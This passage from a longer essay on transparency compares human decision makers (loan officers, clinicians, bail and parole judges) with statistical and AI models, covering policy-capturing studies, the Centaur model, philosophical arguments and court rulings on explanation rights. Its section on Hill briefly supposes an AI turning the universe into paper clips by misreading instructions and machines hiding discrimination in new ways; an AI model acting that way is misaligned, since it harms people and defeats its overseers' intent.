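rating = 8 − 1.5 × (late payments) − 0.5 × (debt ratio, in tens of per cent).

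An application with two late payments and a debt ratio of 40% then has a predicted rating of 3. Judging by the weights, one late payment counts as much with this officer as 30 percentage points on the debt ratio. The formula predicts what the officer will decide, whereas the lender's credit score predicts whether the borrower will repay. Morris and colleagues used the same idea to check what people said about their choices of homes and films.

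### Predicting a judge without describing one

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, developed the method for psychologists' judgements. In one example, two people judged the intelligence of 100 others from nine facts about each, then again several days later. The best weighted sum of these facts correlated 0.95 with one person's judgements and 0.83 with the other's. The first person's two sets of judgements correlated only 0.88 with each other, so the formula fitted about as well as the judge's consistency allowed. For the second person, the formula left about 18% of the consistent variation unexplained.

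Hoffman warned that even perfect prediction of a person's judgements would not show that a researcher had discovered the mental process behind them. For positive numbers, X + Y always equals √(X² + Y² + 2XY), so no set of judgements can show which formula a judge uses. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so a chemist who knows only the formula cannot tell them apart.

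A weighted sum can also fit well when the true rule is something else. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes an experiment in which people learned to estimate the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness. The experimenters calculated the value by multiplying these properties in pairs and adding the products. The best weighted sum of the three properties still correlated 0.97 with the true values. A linear model's close fit to an officer's decisions is therefore weak evidence that the officer weighs each fact separately.

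The weights can also mislead. In another of Hoffman's examples, one fact correlates 0.4 with the judgements, and a second has no correlation with them but correlates 0.71 with the first. Regression gives the second fact a weight of −0.57, even if the judge never saw it. It is a suppressor, like the normal blood pressure in the earlier example. To correct for this, Hoffman multiplied each weight by the fact's correlation with the judgements and rescaled the results to add up to 1, which gives the first fact 1 and the second 0.

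One psychologist gave an elaborate account of how he judged sociability from eight personality scores, some of which counted only in pairs and only when they were extreme. The predictions of a model based on his account had a correlation of 0.88 with his judgements, slightly lower than the 0.91 for a plain weighted sum. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he admitted that this was a sample of one. As he himself warned, the result does not show that the psychologist was adding up scores.

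### Models that outperform the people they imitate

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, found that a model of a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person. He used data on 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 861 personality profiles, each with 11 scores. He fitted a linear model to each clinician's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. Of the 29 models, 25 predicted the diagnoses more accurately than the clinicians they were fitted to. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the clinicians.

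An identity called the lens model equation shows how this can happen:

accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum can predict the diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how well another weighted sum can predict the clinician's judgement. G is the correlation between the two sums. C is the correlation between what the sums leave unexplained in the diagnoses and in the clinician's judgements, so it captures any useful knowledge that the linear model of the clinician misses.

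For the average clinician, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first term is about 0.24 and the second about 0.05. A linear model of the clinician loses the second term, but it applies its weights with perfect consistency, so Rₛ becomes 1 and the first term rises to 0.31. The clinicians knew something that the models missed, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy by slightly more than this knowledge raised it. Averaging the judgements of all 29 clinicians also removed much of the inconsistency. The averaged judgement correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for a linear model of it.

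In 1976 Robert Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them to identify the 30 that had gone bankrupt within three years. According to Dawes, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, compared with 72% for linear models of their judgements. Dawes adds that Goldberg reanalysed the data later that year after rescaling the ratios, many of which had very uneven distributions, and found that 72% of the models outperformed the officers they were based on. Whether the models did better than the officers therefore depended on how the analyst prepared the ratios. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

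Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled studies of tasks resembling real decisions and again found that models of people were, on average, more accurate than the people they modeled. They found no clear evidence that this advantage depended on the field or on whether the people were experts.

### Why crude weights do well

If a model of a clinician does well because it has extracted the clinician's expertise, it should outperform a model with arbitrary weights. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this by putting all the features on the same scale, then choosing the sign of each weight deliberately and its size at random. They also tried giving every feature the same weight. The table shows correlations with the true outcomes, and the last column is for formulas fitted to some outcomes and tested on others.

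| Prediction | People | Models of those people | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Psychology students' first-year grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Lecturers' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the models of people, or better. Fitted weights were clearly best for the 861 patients. With only 90 students and ten features, equal weights predicted grades slightly better than fitted weights, because fitted weights are unstable when there are few cases per feature.

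Weighted sums of the same variables tend to give similar answers when their weights have the same signs. If X and Y are on the same scale and uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y correlate 0.5, as related facts about a borrower might, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.93. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing what to look at and knowing which direction is favourable, but bad at combining the information. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did.

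This robustness helps researchers predict the officer's decisions but makes it harder to understand them, because, as with the choices of films, good predictions don't show that the fitted weights are right. A researcher can get more reliable weights by designing files in which late payments and debt ratios vary independently, but they rarely do in real applications.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 259 tasks from 78 works to see how closely linear models fit people's judgements. The average correlation between a person's judgements and the weighted sum that best fit them was 0.80. People's accuracy averaged 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of the models of them averaged 0.64. The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ.

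A correlation of 0.80 leaves 36% of the variance unexplained. Some of that is inconsistency, but some may come from information the researchers did not record. The unmodelled term C averaged 0.03 when researchers gave people the facts and 0.13 when people had to find or assess the facts themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth add that a single set of weights cannot show whether someone relies on different facts in different cases. An officer might look at income only when the late payments are ambiguous, but the regression would give income a modest weight in every case.

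### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

Court records contain far more decisions than an experiment can collect, but researchers don't design the cases, and the records omit some of what the judge saw. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied more than 550,000 bail cases from New York City. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from defendants' charges and criminal records, then compared its predictions with the judges' decisions.

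The judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed a court date. In a simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk either cut missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% without increasing missed court dates.

The comparison has a selection problem because the data contain outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. If judges jailed some defendants because of worrying behaviour in the courtroom, those defendants could be riskier than released defendants with identical records, in which case the model would underestimate their risk. A lender's data have the same gap, because the lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.

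Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using differences between judges. Suppose lenient judges release 90% of defendants and strict judges release 80%, and the court assigns cases more or less at random. The researchers can take the people whom the lenient judges released and hypothetically jail those the model rates riskiest, until the release rate falls to 80%. They know the outcomes for everyone who remains, because a judge released them. They can then compare these outcomes with those of the defendants whom the strict judges released. The model did better. The strict judges had chosen the additional defendants they jailed from across the range of predicted risk, rather than jailing only the riskiest.

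The researchers also fitted a model to the judges' own decisions, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians. Following this model's predictions would also have led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' decisions did. This suggests that whatever influenced the judges beyond the written record made their predictions worse on balance.

Predicted risk provides a standard for evaluating the judges' decisions but does not reveal the rule that produced them. The judges may have predicted poorly, or they may have considered other things, such as violent crime or a defendant's job, despite the legal standard. The gains remained when Kleinberg and colleagues tried several other outcomes, which makes different aims a less likely explanation, but they could not test every possible aim.

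### What a photograph predicts

Policy capturing can find only the influences a researcher thought to include. In 2024 Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan looked for others by training a deep network to predict, from police booking photographs alone, whether judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would detain a defendant. The detention rate was about 20 percentage points higher in the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted likelihood of detention than in the lowest quarter. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was about 5 points.

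Age, sex, race and skin colour explained only part of this result, as did ratings of traits that psychologists had already studied, such as attractiveness and trustworthiness. To find out what else the network was using, the researchers had a second network gradually alter faces so that the predicted chance of detention rose or fell. They showed people pairs of these images and asked what differed, and the answers pointed to how well-groomed the person looked. After allowing for grooming, they repeated the procedure and found a second characteristic, a fuller or heavier face. Other people then rated real photographs of defendants for both characteristics. Judges had been less likely to detain defendants who were rated as well-groomed or heavy-faced.

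A judge is unlikely to cite a full face as a reason for release, so an interview or an ordinary regression probably would not have found this influence. But the photographs show only a correlation, and Ludwig and Mullainathan present their findings as hypotheses. A defendant who looks unkempt on arrest may also be homeless or intoxicated, and the judge could be responding to signs of either in court. To find out whether the face itself matters, researchers would have to vary the face while keeping the rest of the case the same.

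### Parole rulings and meal breaks

The best-known observational study of judges shows how the order of cases can create a misleading pattern. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings was about 65% at the start of each session and fell nearly to zero by the end. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving things as they are.

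Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Success rates would therefore fall during a session even if the judges never tired. This difference alone is too small to explain a drop from 65% to almost nothing. Danziger and colleagues answered that the drop remained after they controlled for legal representation.

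In 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed out another possible cause of the decline in favourable parole rulings before breaks. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and unfavourable ones about five. If a judge avoids starting a seemingly long case just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be short ones, which tend to end in refusal. His simulations showed that such planning could produce a considerable part of the decline. Tiredness may still affect parole rulings, but these data do not show by how much. A board could find out by hearing its cases in random order and fixing in advance which case comes last before each break.

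### A language model trained on human choices

Policy capturing normally requires a new model for each person and task. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to predict people's choices across many tasks with a single model, Centaur. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. Centaur receives the instructions and a participant's choices so far, and predicts the next choice. It was more accurate than existing psychological models in almost every experiment when tested on participants who were not in its training data. It also predicted choices in some experiments with a new story or structure.

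Binz and colleagues described Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Critics replied that a model can predict behaviour without working the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people typically manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some experiments with an instruction to always choose the same option. Centaur often still predicted the participants' original choices, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in their earlier choices instead of understanding the task. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's behaviour differed more from people's when it had to generate a whole series of choices without a participant's real choices to continue from.

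These objections extend Hoffman's warning to Centaur, a model with 70 billion parameters. Readers could at least inspect the weights in Hoffman's linear models, whereas Centaur replaces a person with a network, and nobody can fully explain either.

Binz and colleagues also showed how such a network could help researchers find a simpler explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from experts of differing reliability. The first proposed rule was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule did not, which showed that the rule was missing a predictable pattern. The researchers examined those choices and found that people sometimes followed the most reliable expert even when the other experts disagreed. A model combining both strategies predicted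 the choices about as well as Centaur and was still easy to understand.

### Watching people learn

The formula fitted to the loan officer's decisions is simulatable and its parts have an intuitive meaning, but these are properties of the formula. It is best treated as a post-hoc explanation of the officer. Because a researcher has tested it against many decisions, it is more useful than an untested explanation. People can use it to predict ratings and notice when the officer departs from past practice. But like an accurate self-report, it provides no algorithmic transparency because it does not show how the officer learned these weights.

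Researchers can fit weights repeatedly while people learn a new task, so that they know every case each person has seen during training. Karelaia and Hogarth compared results from the start and end of training for 163 such tasks, which had about 100 practice cases on average. The correlation between people's judgements and the truth rose by 0.18. When researchers told people how the facts were related to the outcome, people's weights came closer to the right ones and people applied them more consistently. There was no evidence that telling people only the outcome of each case helped. The tasks differed in many other ways, so this comparison is less reliable than an experiment that varied only the feedback.

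These findings about how people learn allow some predictions about new learners. They are much weaker than the theorems for least squares, which give the final weights for any set of records. They also come mostly from laboratory tasks with two or three facts, and the published averages hide differences between individuals. A loan officer learns under worse conditions than in most of these experiments, mainly from outcomes that arrive months or years later and only for loans the bank approved. An officer who wrongly distrusts applicants from one trade and refuses them all will never see the repayments that could correct the mistake.

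## Whether people and machines should meet the same standard

Nobody fully understands how loan officers or deep networks reach their decisions, but many people would demand more transparency from a network that replaced a lender's loan officers. In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British parliament, said that no AI system should have a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that such demands set a double standard, because nobody could give such an explanation for the decisions of a judge or a loan officer.

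### The argument from equal opacity

The argument has three premises:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. We accept people as decision makers, given the transparency they offer.
3. If a degree of transparency is good enough for people, it is good enough for machines that make the same decisions.

If all three are true, stricter demands on machines are unjustified. Zerilli and colleagues support the comparison with evidence that people invent reasons after the fact, and with examples from the courts. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. A judge may also decide which outcome is fair and then search for a precedent that supports it.

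Zerilli and colleagues then argue that we should ask for reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of explaining behaviour. We can explain a loan officer's refusal physically, through neurons and chemistry, or by design, through how memory and judgement work together. Or we can adopt what Dennett called the intentional stance and say that the officer believed the applicant would default and wanted to protect the bank. Nobody requires officers to explain a refusal in any other way, so Zerilli and colleagues see no need to require an account of a network's architecture.

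For machines, they recommend four styles of explanation that Reuben Binns and colleagues collected in 2018. Someone refused a loan might learn that late payments counted heavily against the application, what share of people with a similar debt ratio got a loan, how a similar past borrower fared, or that one fewer late payment would have reversed the decision. A separate program can produce such explanations by varying the inputs and recording the results.

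All four are post-hoc explanations, and at that level the comparison with people seems roughly fair, though it is less fair at other levels. Developers can retrain and alter copies of an opaque network, so in some respects it is more open to study than a person. This strengthens the first premise but also raises the question of why we should settle for what people can offer.

Zerilli and colleagues consider several reasons for treating machines more strictly:

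- **Scale:** one algorithm may decide millions of cases. They reply that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that the standard should depend on the stakes instead of on who decides.
- **Accountability:** nobody can punish an algorithm. They reply that punishment exists to correct bad motives, which an algorithm does not have.
- **Committees:** people who decide in groups have to justify themselves to one another. They reply that groups may accept empty justifications. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people were more willing to let someone go ahead of them at a photocopier if the person gave the reason "because I have to make copies".

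The photocopier study is weak support, because the empty reason helped only when the request was small. Parole boards do not make small decisions.

Zerilli and colleagues also allow that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since those gains would be the reason for using them.

### Systems whose design people can inspect

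In 2022 Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that machines should meet a higher standard in two kinds of situation. One is when a machine's design is faulty. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people, partly because an automatic system pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. From the intentional stance, the system did this because it "believed" that the nose was too high. That explanation is little help to an investigator, who needs to know why the designers let one sensor have so much influence.

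The brain's design can also matter when explaining what people do. Some neurological disorders make patients swear involuntarily, and nobody would say these patients swear because they want to insult someone. But engineers can usually inspect and change an algorithm's design, whereas neuroscientists can rarely do either with a brain. Zerilli and colleagues accept that a decision should be as transparent as possible if the drawbacks are not too great. Günther and Kasirzadeh point out that this principle already favours a higher standard for machines, because machines can be made more transparent than people. They add that people are responsible for the algorithms they design but not, in the same way, for one another's brains.

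The aircraft system followed rules that engineers had written, so the example does not directly apply to systems that learn. In a trained credit model, the equivalent fault might lie in the records it was trained on or in the loss function. An investigator would then need to understand how the model was trained as well as the finished model.

In the other situation, nobody can put the network's reasons into words. Suppose a network that recognises dogs relies on an internal feature that computes x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅ from the colours of four pixels. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity. An explanation in everyday terms would only approximate the network's reasons, and nobody could check whether it was faithful. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we then have to rely on explanations of the network's design.

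Later work on internal features weakens this argument, because researchers can now label some of what a network computes and test those labels, though they still cannot do this for most of it. An explanation of the network's design may also not help a loan applicant much. A lender could disclose the number of layers, the loss function and the source of the data without showing why the network rejected a particular application.

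### Reasons as commitments

Peters denies that people and machines are always equally opaque, because giving a reason can change how a person decides later. Suppose a recruiter rejects a candidate and cites a lack of experience. Colleagues will object if the recruiter then hires someone with even less, so the recruiter has a motive to apply the stated reason consistently. Even if the recruiter made up the reason, it can become a real cause of later decisions. Philosophers call this effect of self-description "mindshaping".

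Later studies of choice blindness provide some evidence. When participants saw the same pairs of faces again, they tended to choose the face they had defended, even though they had originally preferred the other. In a 2018 study, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about their political opinions. Many accepted the altered opinions as their own, and the change was still measurable a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for it.

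Peters contrasts this with a program that explains a separate network's predictions. If the network predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the program gives age as the reason because age is correlated with ethnicity in the records, the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A person who gave age as the reason would be under pressure to start using it.

Peters also argues that opaque intuitions can have a rational origin. Doctors learn explicit rules in training, apply them until they become automatic, and may eventually forget the reasons for them. He grants that people can absorb stereotypes in the same way, so knowing that an intuition came from training is reassuring only if we also know what the training contained.

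Mindshaping does little for an applicant who has already been refused, because it cannot make a false explanation of a past decision true. It also does not remove other influences on later decisions. A loan officer who claims to base decisions on late payments may begin to weigh them consistently and still favour well-groomed applicants.

Complaints about inconsistency are rare, and Peters infers from this that people's stated reasons are mostly reliable. The noise audits suggest that complaints could instead be rare because nobody notices the inconsistency. Executives at the insurance company had greatly underestimated how much their underwriters disagreed.

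The contrast with machines is also weaker for language models that write out their reasoning before answering. That reasoning can influence the answer, and developers can train a model to make its reports more accurate, as Plunkett and colleagues did. Such a model has no reputation to protect, but its explanations are sometimes connected to its decisions, unlike those of the machines Peters describes.

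### Familiar and unfamiliar failures

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that machines may be as transparent as people but denies that this makes them equally acceptable. Hill argues that we tolerate opacity in people because the hidden processes are fairly stable, similar from one person to the next, and safe, in that we know roughly what they can lead to. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals.

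Hill's most dramatic example is an AI system that turns the universe into paper clips because it follows its instructions in a strange way. No human decision maker would do that, however poorly they explained their decisions. He applies the same reasoning to discrimination. Human prejudice tends to follow familiar patterns, but a machine might discriminate in new ways and hide it in new ways, so showing that people are prejudiced too does not answer his worry.

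People are alike only up to a point. In the noise audit, judges gave very different sentences for the same burglary, though every sentence was a recognisable response to a burglary. The experiments with random seeds and narrow fine-tuning support Hill's claim that machines are less predictable than people.

Hill's reply concerns what a learning procedure will produce and how the result will behave in new conditions. This is close to Lipton's question about algorithmic transparency, although Hill does not use the term. Long observation and thorough testing might also show that an opaque system is stable and safe, so the reply does not imply that a system must be transparent before anyone uses it. Hill says that the difference between AI and people might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI that changed slowly and had a long, predictable record. A credit score that a lender has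 used unchanged for decades comes much closer to this than a network retrained every month.

### What decision makers owe to applicants

In 2023 David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argued that decision makers owe duties of consideration to the people whose cases they decide, and that relying on an opaque system can violate those duties. The duties concern what decision makers should know and how they should act on it. A lender, for example, should have good reason to think that the facts behind a refusal are relevant to repayment. If the lender cannot tell which facts a network used, accurate predictions may not be enough to meet this duty.

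This duty falls on the lender, so it need not involve a double standard. A manager who approves every refusal based on an officer's unexplained hunch seems open to the same objection. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) similarly argues that opaque decisions can threaten autonomy whether a person or a machine makes them. It notes that hiring committees give only broad reasons, such as unconvincing references, and never describe what happened in their members' brains. The right standard for machines would likewise accept limited access to their workings.

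Muralidharan and Savulescu go further and question whether transparency about inner workings is the right goal. They argue that fairness, trust, and the ability to contest decisions and plan around them depend more on whether an algorithm's decisions can be justified. A score can be transparent without being justified, for example if a lender publishes every weight but the score penalises people for their postcode.

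### Replacing opaque models

In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers behind the work on Rashomon sets, urged developers to stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. She argues, in a passage that Peters quotes, that if an explanation were completely faithful to the original model, nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong about some cases.

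This argument is convincing for a simple model that stands in for the whole network, but less convincing for a statement about one decision. "You would have got the loan with one fewer late payment" can be entirely true of a network without describing the rest of its behaviour.

Rudin also argues that opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones, at least for tables of meaningful features. Her example is a short list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. The program that found them also proves that no other list of the same kind has a lower total of training error plus a penalty for length. The list is short enough to be simulatable,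 and its learning algorithm has the kind of guarantee Lipton had in mind.

Rudin's critics object that accuracy should come first. The philosopher Alex John London observed in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and argued that careful testing matters more than explanation. Bonezzi and colleagues found that participants overestimated how well they understood judges and doctors. The researchers conclude, in a passage quoted in The Psychologist, that stricter transparency standards for algorithms that outperform people may harm society. The magazine's writer adds that someone first has to show that the algorithms are more accurate. Rudin can accept most of this, because her argument applies where an interpretable model performs equally well.

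Her position is harder to defend for images and text. Her group built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of stored examples. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that such a network could match image regions that people think look nothing alike, so its comparisons may be harder to follow than they seem. The apartment-price experiments raise a different problem, because people who could see a simple model's weights were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes.

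### COMPAS in court

The best-known legal case about an opaque score is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

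The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information that went into the scores, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required sentencing reports to warn judges that the weights are secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that some studies had found higher scores for minority offenders.

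COMPAS is probably opaque more because it is secret than because it is complex. In its guide, the company describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of a few measures, such as age and history of violence, but doesn't give the weights. If that is right, the score is a linear model, and publishing the weights would make it about as simulatable as a credit score.

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a logistic regression with only two features, age and number of previous convictions, was 66.8% accurate at predicting rearrest in the Florida data, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. They wrote that COMPAS may use up to 137 features, but the company replied that the risk score uses only six. Either way, the result supports Rudin's claim that secrecy and complexity did not make COMPAS more accurate.

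Marx and colleagues found that linear classifiers with almost the same error rate could disagree about many defendants in recidivism data. So even if a two-feature model is about as accurate as COMPAS, the two may work differently, and a defendant could not use the simpler model to find out why COMPAS gave a certain score.

Dressel and Farid also found that people recruited online predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS from a short description of each defendant. Participants learned after each prediction whether it was right, feedback that judges do not get. In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that people without this feedback did considerably worse than statistical models. We may therefore accept less accuracy from people than the original experiment suggested.

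### Why a formula is not an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that certain social and demographic data had equal weight.

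A court in Vienna asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert said the woman should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. To let her check this, the firm would also have to list scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. With this information, someone good at arithmetic could have reproduced her score, which is roughly what Lipton means by simulatability.

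According to the EU court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must instead describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate for the firm to say how much different data would have changed the result. Supplying an algorithm is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that a detailed description of every step would not be enough either.

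If the lender sent its refused applicant only the formula for the credit score, the applicant might not know what to do with it. It would help more to learn how much one fewer late payment would have raised the estimated probability of repayment. This is one of the styles of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend.

However, a simple explanation is harder to check than a formula. The Vienna court suspected that Dun & Bradstreet's information was false because it indicated very good credit for a woman who had failed the assessment. The EU court ruled that a firm claiming a trade secret must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. An expert can therefore examine the formula even if the applicant receives only a short explanation.

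### The AI Act and the role of human decisions

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness or the risk of reoffending. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever used the system must then explain its role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, Article 86 can apply when a loan officer uses a score but makes the final decision.

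Article 86 appears to apply already, because the Act's general date of application remained 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk systems, and the National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems such as those used in credit assessment and law enforcement. But these duties are in Chapter III of the Act, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The practical effect of Article 86 before December 2027 is still uncertain, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying them are in Chapter III.

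Neither European right covers an officer who decides without a computer, but American credit law applies the same standard to people and scoring systems. Since 1976 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled refused applicants to specific reasons. The official commentary on its main regulation requires these to be the factors that the lender actually scored or that the person deciding actually considered. Compliance is easier to verify for a score, because the lender can calculate how much each factor contributed to it.

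### Demands that reach the learning algorithm

Most of these arguments and rules concern a finished decision maker:

| Argument or rule | What it calls for | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Zerilli and colleagues | Reasons for a decision | Post-hoc explanation |
| Günther and Kasirzadeh | An account of the design | Decomposability, sometimes algorithmic transparency |
| Peters | Reasons that guide later decisions | Post-hoc explanation |
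| Hill | Stable, predictable and safe processes | Algorithmic transparency |
| Duties of consideration | Knowledge of which facts counted, and whether they should | Decomposability |
| Rudin | A model that people can follow | Simulatability and decomposability |
| *Loomis* | Checkable inputs and warnings about the score | Mostly disclosure |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Which data the firm used, and how | Faithful post-hoc explanation |
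| Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Post-hoc explanation |

Some legal demands concern Lipton's question of whether a model will work on new cases. *Loomis* requires warnings that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population and that its users need to keep adjusting it as populations change.

Idaho went further in 2019 with a law on the tools that courts use to assess risk before trial. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) describes it as a broad requirement for transparency about models and data. The law lets the public inspect the data used to build and validate a tool, and developers cannot cite trade secrets to refuse a defendant's request for that data. With the data and the method, an independent statistician could refit the tool and measure how much its scores depend on particular records.

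The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to document their training methods, their data and what the system is meant to optimise. The documentation is for regulators, not applicants, and the requirement is among those postponed to December 2027 for credit scoring. Describing a training method is much easier than predicting its results, so a developer could comply fully without knowing how a second training run would differ. No comparable rule requires a bank to record the cases a loan officer learned from.
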